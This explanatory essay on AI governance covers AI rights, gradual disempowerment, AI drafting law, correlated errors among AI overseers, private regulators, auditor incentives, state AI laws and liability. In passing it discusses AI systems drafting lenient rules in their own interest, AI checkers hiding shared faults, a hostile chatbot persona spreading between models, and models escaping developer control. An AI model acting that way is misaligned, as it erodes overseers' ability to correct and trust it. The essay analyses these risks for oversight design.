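The claim that rights can't make conflict more likely depends on the first game being a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it might instead be a game in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. In that case, humans and AIs might have stayed at peace without the rights, which could add to the danger by helping AIs grow stronger.

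They also argue that granting rights too early would do little harm, because humans would unite to revoke them if AIs did something frightening. This weakens their proposal, because the easier it is for humans to revoke the rights, the less AIs can rely on them. AIs would also have no equivalent of Parliament to stop a frightened government from revoking their rights.

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions whether preventing the loss of human control should be the main goal. People who agree with him may accept some of these risks for the AIs' sake. Salib and Goldstein can't use this argument, because they defend the rights as a way to keep humans safe.

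### Who would pay to build them?

A company that spends a billion dollars training an AI expects to keep what the AI earns. If the AI owned its wages and could leave, the company might never recover the cost, so it might not build the AI.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive accepts that companies would have to persuade their AIs to hand over wages to cover the costs of training and running them. He sees this as an advantage because it would give companies a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. But a company might find it easier to train its AIs to give up their wages than to make them generally trustworthy. An AI that handed over everything it earned would have no savings to lose in a war.

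Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might gain more from an AI's work by paying for it than by forcing it, even while the AI is weak. Even if humans as a whole gained more, the company that paid for the training might not, because the gains could go to the AI and its customers. Salib and Goldstein don't expect companies to give their less aligned systems bank accounts unless the law requires it.

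Anyone who thinks misaligned AGI is too dangerous to build would welcome a weaker motive to build it. Salib and Goldstein say that banning such systems until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible, but they see political and international obstacles. Their own proposal faces similar obstacles, because a company that wanted to keep its AIs' wages could move to a country where AIs had no rights.

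## Do institutions survive a large shift in power?

Salib and Goldstein's plan needs courts that would still enforce AIs' promises to humans once the AIs were stronger. Ordinary people have long lived under rulers stronger than themselves, and in many countries they still gained the right to vote, fair trials and public schools. Whether people could keep these alongside far more capable machines depends partly on why rulers granted them.

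### Why rulers shared power

One explanation, from the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), is that European rulers needed money and men for their wars and had to bargain with the people who could supply them. A king who must send soldiers to every farm to collect a tax keeps little of what he takes, so he may do better to get the consent of taxpayers' representatives first. Later governments also needed educated workers and willing conscripts, which gave them reasons to pay for schools and widen the vote.

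Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on fear in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Nineteenth-century elites could have calmed a crowd by promising it money, but they would have had little reason to keep paying after the crowd went home. Suppose a revolt would be worth 40 to the workers, who can revolt this year and have a one-in-ten chance of being able to in each of the next 19 years. The rich will pay them 10 in any year when a revolt is possible and nothing in other years. The workers can expect 10 now and 19 later, a total of 29, so they revolt. If the rich instead give them the vote, and they use it to obtain 3 every year, they get 60 over the 20 years and don't revolt. The rich pay more this way, but they avoid a revolution that might have taken everything they had.

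*Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, begins with how powerful people deal with one another. Leaders who can each raise armed men keep the peace because each has privileges, such as a trade monopoly, that fighting would destroy. They first make law to settle their own disputes, and only some societies later extend it to everyone.

These accounts differ over whom rulers had to satisfy, but in each, people gain rights because somebody powerful needs their cooperation or fears their resistance. If the accounts are correct, those rights are in danger when the powerful no longer need or fear the people who hold them.

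### States that live on oil

Governments funded mainly by oil are the closest test of the theory. An oil field needs few workers, and much of the revenue goes to the state. The government can therefore keep taxes low, buy support with public spending and pay for more police. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 and tested whether fuel exports predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of industrialised countries, and the country's earlier score. Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, the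 score would be roughly 1.5 points lower than without them.

Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its earnings go to private owners. Oil also did less harm in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new field producing $10 billion a year lowers the score by 0.93 in a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, but by 0.16 if the average income is $8,000.

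Some specialists doubt that taxes explain the pattern. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence that people in the Middle East had ever responded to taxation by demanding that the government account for how it spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy.

A country may also have both oil and a dictator for some older reason, such as its colonial history. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past, so that permanent differences between countries couldn't produce the result. They found no sign that oil held democracy back. Ross had reported in a footnote to his own paper that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he made this kind of comparison.

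Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Only four countries produced significant amounts of oil in 1949, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries did. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Oil still had an effect when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past.

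The argument about timing is convincing, since oil money can't free a government from depending on its taxpayers until the government receives it. The cause is less certain, because democracy spread through Latin America and Eastern Europe in those years and largely missed the Middle East, perhaps for reasons other than oil. The effect also isn't universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

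The comparison with oil states may overstate the risk AI poses to established democracies, because these studies mainly concern dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, and Norway remained a democracy while exporting fuel worth 13% of its GDP. The comparison may also understate the risk, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its army, police and ministries, and AI might remove that need too.

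It would also matter who received the profits from AI. A government that taxed them heavily could resemble an oil state after 1980. If the companies kept the profits, the government would still need its other taxpayers, but the companies might become powerful enough to dictate government policy.

### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the dependence theory to AI. In its scenario, people lose influence because companies, audiences and governments keep finding that they can manage without them. This happens without any AI seizing power, and each system may do exactly what its owner asks.

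In the economy, the shift in power begins with work. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut a firm that doesn't, so even reluctant employers follow. Students and companies then have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon match, which speeds up the replacement. As people earn less, businesses turn to customers with more to spend, including companies run by AI. People might live comfortably on dividends or state payments and still lose influence over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run companies would outbid them for land and energy.

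Culture has a different safeguard. Harmful ideas need people to hold and spread them, so a sect that ruins its members eventually dies out. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of text were then enough to make some other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the case showed that a pattern of behaviour could pass from one company's model to another's without anyone planning it.

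Governments would depend less on their citizens' money if they could tax AI profits instead. Suppose a government spends 100 a year and raises 80 of it by taxing people's wages and purchases. If it rules so badly that people earn and spend a quarter less, it loses 20. If taxes on AI profits supplied 80 and people only 20, it would lose 5 from the same drop. Automated surveillance and weapons would also make a revolt less of a threat, especially if the government replaced soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, with obedient AI systems.

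Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution rescues a failing one, the problem can move from one to the other. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, it makes up for lost wages, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include many processes that make matters worse but omit those that would counteract them. People act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they think it will fail. Workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike or vote against it while employers and politicians still needed them. Jedlička therefore thinks serious conflict is more likely than a smooth decline. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be gradual, but it doesn't show who would win. A government facing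 riots, for example, would have a stronger motive to automate its police.

### Pensioners, minorities and slow adoption

Dependence can't fully explain why people have rights, because many people with little bargaining power have them. Hanson's pensioners do, and so do small religious minorities, which can't threaten a modern state. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, although enslaved people had no votes. Moral conviction can protect people, and so can indirect self-interest. Most workers expect to become pensioners themselves, and a court that protects a small sect applies rules that larger churches also rely on.

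However, the weak in these examples have stronger allies. Pensions are fairly safe because taxpayers fund them and because pensioners and their families vote. If nearly everybody lived like a pensioner, few people would have the economic power to defend the rest. Weak groups can also keep their rights but lose most of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues mention the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

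Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). After a capability is invented, it usually takes decades to spread through the economy because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electricity, since their owners first had to redesign them around it. People are also slower to adopt a technology where mistakes are dangerous. If AI spreads at this pace, legislatures and courts will have time to respond.

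The evidence as of 2026 supports part of this. No government depends on revenue from AI as Kuwait depends on revenue from oil, and states still rely on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. So there has been no test yet of whether a whole population could keep its rights the way pensioners do after they stop working.

But AI has spread quickly in some kinds of work, including government. Kolt notes that in December 2025 the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, said Claude Code had written all of his contributions to the project over the previous thirty days. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with AI. Some American judges had already admitted using AI after others pointed out invented material in their rulings. Officials can start using a chatbot long before their institution decides whether to allow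 it. Slow adoption across the economy may therefore protect courts and ministries less than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests.

### When AI helps to make the law

Kolt describes three roles that AI agents may play in a legal system. They are subjects of law in practice when they do things the law forbids or requires, as the start-up founder's three agents did. They are users of law when they sign a contract for market data or go to court because the data never arrived. An agent can't currently sue in its own name, but it could hire a person to act for it, and several websites already let AI agents hire people. They are makers and enforcers of law when they draft a statute, decide a case or choose whom to fine.

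An AI that makes law can influence the rules that govern it. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. This was fairly harmless because ChatGPT had no stake in water meters. But Kolt points out that an agent asked to draft cryptocurrency regulations might make them lenient because it trades online, or because other agents do.

Anthropic has already let its models help write their own rules. The "constitution" it published in January 2026 for its Claude models lists five employees and "several Claude models" as its authors, and says that the models often supplied the first draft. The employees invited this help and could reject any sentence, so the models weren't seizing power. But a reviewer can easily miss what a draft leaves out, which would matter more if the model's goals differed from the company's.

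Companies already use lobbying to shape the laws that bind them, and legislators must obey the laws they pass. Voters can punish politicians who write themselves loopholes, if they notice. Kolt worries that AI could make this harder by producing rules faster than people can learn them, or by giving legal reasons that people can't follow.

Enforcement by AI has its own dangers. Police and officials now miss most minor offences, which leaves some room for people to disobey an unjust law. If AI agents detected and punished almost every offence, civil disobedience would become much harder. Anyone challenging a law in court might face penalties before the case was heard. Whoever controlled the agents could also choose which laws they enforced. A developer might tell them to overlook its own violations, and a government might direct them at its critics.

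### Checks that fail together

Constitutions limit such abuses by dividing power among institutions that can stop one another. Evans and colleagues want to do the same with AI systems. For example, a court's AI could check whether an executive agency's AI assesses people's risk in a way the constitution allows. This works only if the court's AI has no incentive to hide the agency's mistakes and can detect mistakes that the agency's AI missed.

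Suppose an agency's AI misses 10% of the unlawful provisions in the rules it drafts, and the court's AI also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% of the unlawful provisions get past both. If the court's AI misses half of those that the agency's AI missed, 5% get through. If the two fail in exactly the same places, the court's AI catches none of the provisions that the agency's AI missed, and all 10% get through.

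Kolt expects many legal AIs to share the same weaknesses, because only a handful of underlying models perform well enough to support them. An AI that drafts a statute and an AI that interprets it might come from the same company and have the same blind spots. He calls the result a "legal monoculture", but he gives no measurements to support this prediction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel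 and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a court's AI would miss what an agency's AI had missed. The models were also older than today's, and choosing an answer from a list is very different from reviewing a statute. Still, the link between accuracy and shared mistakes is a bad sign for any plan that relies on better AIs to check one another. A government that bought AIs from two companies might get less protection than it expected.

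Separate suppliers also don't guarantee separate interests, as Lee's mixed markets suggest. Two AIs with different blind spots could still gain from hiding the same fault. Human judges help because they have different interests from the machines and make different mistakes. A judge who reads only an AI's summary of the case loses some of this advantage.

### One supplier for every branch

If one company supplied the AI for a country's ministries, courts and police, the constitution would still divide power among them. But a single software update could change how all of them behaved, and a flaw in the model could affect every branch on the same day.

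A state that could still overrule the company could buy from competitors, break the company up or reserve certain posts for people. The drawback is that the second-best model may be noticeably worse than the best. A government that feared a foreign rival might refuse a worse model for its army, even if it accepted one for its courts.

The danger is different if a country's leader controls the dominant AI system. Companies might then pose no threat, but the leader would need fewer soldiers, officials and taxpayers. After 1688, England's Parliament could withhold taxes that the Crown needed. A legislature that couldn't withhold anything the leader needed would have to rely on the leader's willingness to obey the law.

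Markets and courts might continue even if nobody could overrule the dominant AI system. People could still own houses, sign contracts and sue one another, much as villagers under an emperor could settle disputes in their own courts. Those courts couldn't bind the emperor, and he could close them. People's safety would depend on the AI system's goals, so its developers would need to have solved alignment before it became that powerful.

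## Can licensed private regulators and auditors oversee AI companies?

As long as people can still overrule AI systems, governments can make rules for the companies that build them. Officials have to find out what the companies are building and write rules that won't be out of date by the time they take effect. Hadfield thinks both will be hard to do through ordinary regulation.

Outside auditors can test a finished model by sending it questions, for example to see how a chatbot answers people who mention suicide. But they wouldn't know how often real users raise the subject or which filters had shaped the replies, and the company could change the model the next day. Training a comparable model to study instead would cost tens of millions of dollars.

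Detailed rules are hard to write for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A draft Chinese standard from 2024 requires a model to correctly answer a set percentage of questions from a standard list, which a company could achieve by training the model on the list. In a 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, but didn't specify which tests to run. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage risks and leaves much of the detail to industry-led private standards bodies. Hadfield objects that this lets private companies decide how much risk the public should bear.

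### A market for regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another approach in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Private regulators would write and enforce the detailed rules, and the government would regulate the regulators. For the risk that AI helps somebody make a biological weapon, the scheme would work like this:

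1. The government sets an outcome. It might say that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or charities, if they can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every AI company must hire one of them, and can choose the cheapest or most efficient.
4. The regulator works out the details. It might have biologists try to get dangerous help from the model, then tell the company what to fix.
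5. A company that satisfies its regulator has satisfied the government. A company without a regulator pays penalties.
6. The government keeps testing the regulators, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fail.

The main attraction of private regulators is that they could make money by inventing better tests. Hadfield argues that nobody yet has a reliable science of measuring what AI models can do, and that building one will take more money and talent than governments are likely to provide. A private regulator could raise money from investors and expand if its methods worked.

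A similar arrangement already exists in American finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, makes rules for its members, who trade securities for customers, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve those rules. But FINRA has no competitors, although the 1938 law behind it allowed for several such bodies.

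Hadfield's scheme also lets the government judge results without understanding the technology. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles, self-driving cars approved by one regulator have three, and those approved by another have six. The government can suspend the second regulator based on these crash rates alone.

This is much harder for biological weapons. A regulator could approve dangerous models for ten years before anyone used one in an attack, so the absence of attacks would be little evidence that its methods work. The government would have to test some models itself, but the reason for using private regulators was that it lacks the experts and access to do so. Hadfield accepts that the government would need technical staff, but thinks that overseeing regulators would demand less of them than overseeing AI companies directly.

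The market might also be too small. Hadfield expects fewer regulators than AI companies, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so there might be two or three regulators for them. Her proposal relies on having several so that the government can realistically revoke a licence. If there were only two, revoking one licence could leave half the industry without a regulator, and the remaining regulator would have a monopoly.

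### A register of frontier models

A government that knows little about AI models can't easily decide which outcomes to require. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register to give it this knowledge. Before deploying a model more advanced than GPT-4, then the largest available, a company would have to tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the risks. The model wouldn't have to pass any test. The information would stay confidential, as tax returns do, and the threshold would rise as models improved.

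Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, as they would under Hadfield's separate scheme for AI agents. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not yet looked for, officials could ask the others about it. Officials could also suspend a model's registration, and businesses would then have to stop using the model.

The register would rely on what companies chose to write. Hadfield wants penalties for fraud and omissions, but officials who see only the company's own account may not notice an omission unless employees or outside auditors tell them. Also, the original proposal applied to developers that wanted to deploy a model, so a company might use a dangerous one internally for months before the government heard about it.

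### Competing to be lenient

An AI company choosing a regulator has a reason to prefer one that finds few problems. *Regulatory Markets* says private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any regulator that failed to achieve the government's outcomes would lose its licence. The scheme therefore depends on how likely a failing regulator is to lose its licence.

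Suppose a strict regulator could earn an extra $3 million this year by going easy on its clients, and its licence is worth $45 million in future profits. Leniency becomes unprofitable once the chance of losing the licence exceeds about 7%. A government could probably make the risk that high. But if there were so few regulators that the government revoked a licence in only one of every ten cases of leniency it detected, it would have to detect about 67% of all cases.

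Credit rating agencies have faced the same temptation for decades. A company or bank that borrows by selling bonds pays an agency to grade the risk that it won't repay. Investors used to pay for these grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the grades that the two agencies gave the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its grades were lower than Moody's. After it began charging borrowers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

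Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as a third rating agency, Fitch, won more business, the two established agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. This is a concern for regulatory markets, which rely on competition.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them to cautious investors. A bank could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the most favourable one. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and they could have made that mistake regardless of who paid them.

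Defenders of regulatory markets can reply that the US government never required credit rating agencies to meet an accuracy standard, whereas Hadfield's regulators would have to meet targets or close. Even so, the agencies show the risk of relying on a licence alone. Regulators had written credit ratings into the rules for banks and investment funds, so shutting out one of the main agencies would have disrupted the markets it served.

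### Paying regulators to look

The government could also pay private regulators itself, but some ways of paying them would make matters worse. Bova, Di Stefano and Han study this in *Both eyes open* (2023) with an evolutionary game, a model in which regulators and AI companies gradually copy the strategies that have earned the most.

A bounty for every unsafe company caught is the obvious way to pay regulators, but it can favor superficial inspection. Bova and his co-authors warn that companies will learn how hard each regulator looks and behave accordingly. Suppose a thorough inspection costs a regulator 2 more than a superficial one, and the bounty is 10. A company that knows its regulator is thorough will behave safely, so the regulator earns no bounty and is 2 worse off. A company with a superficial regulator will cut corners without being caught. That regulator earns no bounty either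 but avoids the extra cost, so superficial inspection spreads.

They recommend paying every regulator by default and withholding the money only if the government discovers that the regulator missed something it should have found. In the example, the thorough regulator now gets 10 and spends 2, leaving 8. The superficial one gets 10 unless the government discovers what it missed, so if the chance of discovery is 50%, it can expect 5. Thorough inspection is more profitable whenever that chance is above 20%.

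The better payment therefore works only if somebody checks the regulators' work often enough. The model also requires a government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator, and it leaves practical questions open, such as whether new regulatory firms could avoid being bought by the companies they were supposed to oversee.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly audit from an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator in 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers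 made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing them. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

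Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they too reported more honestly under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firms seem to have changed their behaviour when their pay and their chance of being caught changed.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. This reduction matters more than the honest reports, because an accurate report is of little use if nobody acts on it. The plants presumably expected the regulator to act, since it already had the power to fine them or shut them down.

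The experiment can't fully separate the effects of assignment, central payment and rechecking, because the researchers introduced them together. They added extra pay for accuracy later, on top of the other changes. A government that adopted only one of these changes might get a much smaller improvement.

AI models are also harder to measure than chimney smoke. Two inspectors using the same instrument on the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams testing whether an AI model will give dangerous help may use different methods and disagree in good faith. Hadfield describes current tests of this kind as largely improvised. Some of an AI auditor's work is closer to inspecting a chimney, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised. Who chooses and pays the auditor probably matters for both kinds of work.

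### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had similar safety and transparency laws, but without this requirement. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

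From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

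The auditor gets a legal right to the material it reasonably needs, which is an improvement on current practice. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could work at OpenAI only because the company let them in.

The audit is still a weaker test than checking for Hadfield's outcomes. Suppose a company's plan says it will delay any model that exceeds a certain danger threshold. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests and delayed any models that exceeded it. The company can get a clean report even if the threshold is much too high. Because the company wrote the plan, it has largely decided for itself how much risk is acceptable, which is what Hadfield objects to in existing regulation.

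The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The fee rule prevents a company from paying extra for a clean report, but the company can still hire another auditor the next year. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and would otherwise keep the work for ten years could lose $18 million by writing a damaging report in the first year.

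Illinois has no procedure for rechecking audits. The company sends the state a copy of the report after removing trade secrets and other sensitive details, and the audit rules give the state no right to the full version. The company may also bar the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. These limits protect secrets, but they would make it hard to check later whether the auditor did the work properly.

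The penalties are small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. By Becker's calculation, a single fine would not deter a company that could save $20 million by skipping a round of tests, even if the company were certain to pay. Bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine, because it has to publish the auditor's findings.

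Illinois will also have a limited register from January 2027. Companies will have to file their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not the details of each model, which Hadfield's register would include. The Act goes further than her proposal in one respect, by requiring companies to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

### California

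California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Neither requires an AI company to hire one.

The final text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI. The agency must also set procedures for withdrawing the designation, for example from auditors with conflicts of interest. Designated auditors report to the state each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. A company may pay an auditor at market rates if, as in Illinois, the fee doesn't depend on the result.

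This resembles the licensing step in a regulatory market, but without an outcome for the auditors to achieve. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission on AI standards and safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law instead has the agency consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A company has one modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues it for harm caused by its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

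The second law regulates the auditors directly. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to join a public register from January 2029. Auditors can't assess their own work or look for a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from working for the company for a year afterwards, but the final version doesn't, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

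Registered auditors must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years. The agency may investigate if it receives a complaint, and it can remove an auditor that broke the rules. Accountants answer to their professional board instead. This partly reproduces the arrangement in Gujarat, because auditors know that somebody might examine their work. But the auditor gives its report to the company, which is unlikely to complain that the report was too lenient. Complaints may be most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects if they report misconduct.

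### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of checks. Companies monitor their own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

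The accord covers more of the country than the state laws do, and companies can begin before 2028, but it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the commitment morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. If a company hired a lenient auditor, the other signatories could complain, but the accord gives the government no power to replace the auditor.

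The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | No routine rechecks |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Independent staff repeat some measurements |
| Regulatory markets | The AI company, from a licensed list | The AI company | The government tests regulators and can revoke licences |
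| Illinois | The AI company | The AI company | No set procedure |
| California | The AI company, if it wants an audit | The AI company | The state can withdraw designation or registration |
| White House accord | Each AI company | Not specified | Not specified |

Under all of the new arrangements, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Regulatory markets also let companies choose and pay their private regulators, so they depend heavily on the government's checks. Hadfield writes that their integrity "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the private regulators.

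### Borrowing more from Gujarat

A state could combine the two designs by licensing several auditors and assigning them to companies at random. Auditors would still compete for licences by developing better tests, but they couldn't win clients by being lenient. However, Hadfield relies mainly on companies shopping around to keep regulation cheap, and random assignment would prevent that. The state would have to set the fees, and might set them too high, or too low to pay for a thorough audit.

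Illinois's Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law, so the legislature could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditors itself. Rechecking audits would also be manageable, since with six large developers, repeating one audit in five would mean about one repeat a year.

Finding the auditors may be harder. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. If only three firms qualified, random assignment would give each company a one-in-three chance of getting the same firm again, and the firms would soon know who was likely to recheck their work. They might then be lenient with one another, as rival sellers are when each expects the other to retaliate.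 A state could avoid this by employing a few specialists to do the rechecking, starting with the simplest facts, such as whether the tests in a company's report took place.

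## Can liability and insurance make AI companies careful?

An auditor may find that an AI company skipped its safety tests, but the company still needs a reason to run them. Liability provides that reason by making the company pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay for all of this harm will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance each year of giving medical advice that causes $50 million of injuries. If the company is liable for them, its expected cost is $2.5 million a year. Tests costing $1 million would cut the chance to 1% and the expected cost to $500,000, so the company runs them. A second set, also costing $1 million, would halve the remaining risk but save only $250,000, so the company skips it. The government doesn't have to choose the tests. A post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that liability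 also works when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because the amount a company pays depends on the injuries that actually occur.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. If the company ran the first tests and the chatbot still injured people, the victims would probably get nothing under negligence and $50 million under strict liability.

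Negligence and strict liability both lead the company to run the first tests and skip the second, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to offer the chatbot at all. If the tested chatbot earns $300,000 a year, the company keeps it under negligence but withdraws it under strict liability, because it would have to pay for the expected injuries, which cost $500,000.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants strict liability for the most advanced systems. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing them to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Weil argues that under negligence, a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that there may be none if nobody can predict what a model will do.

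Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the liability standard for AI developers. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model does, while other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a model that finds software flaws earns its developer $15 million, helps criminals do $20 million of damage and saves everyone else $100 million. Under strict liability, the developer would withdraw the model, although society gains from it. A court deciding whether the release was negligent could take the $100 million into account.

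Ramakrishnan also thinks a court can find that releasing a model was itself negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that selling a drug can be negligent if the drug is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour.

Under either rule, a company may prefer not to look for dangers, because its own test results can show that it knew about a risk, and a jury may then award punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that lets anyone download its model keeps fewer records of how people use it, so the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attacker used that model. Releasing a model this way can therefore reduce the company's legal risk even though it increases the danger to others. For these reasons, Ramakrishnan wants the government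 or neutral experts to check developers' safety work as well.

### Where the law stands

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has since barred AI companies from using a similar defence, and it also lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

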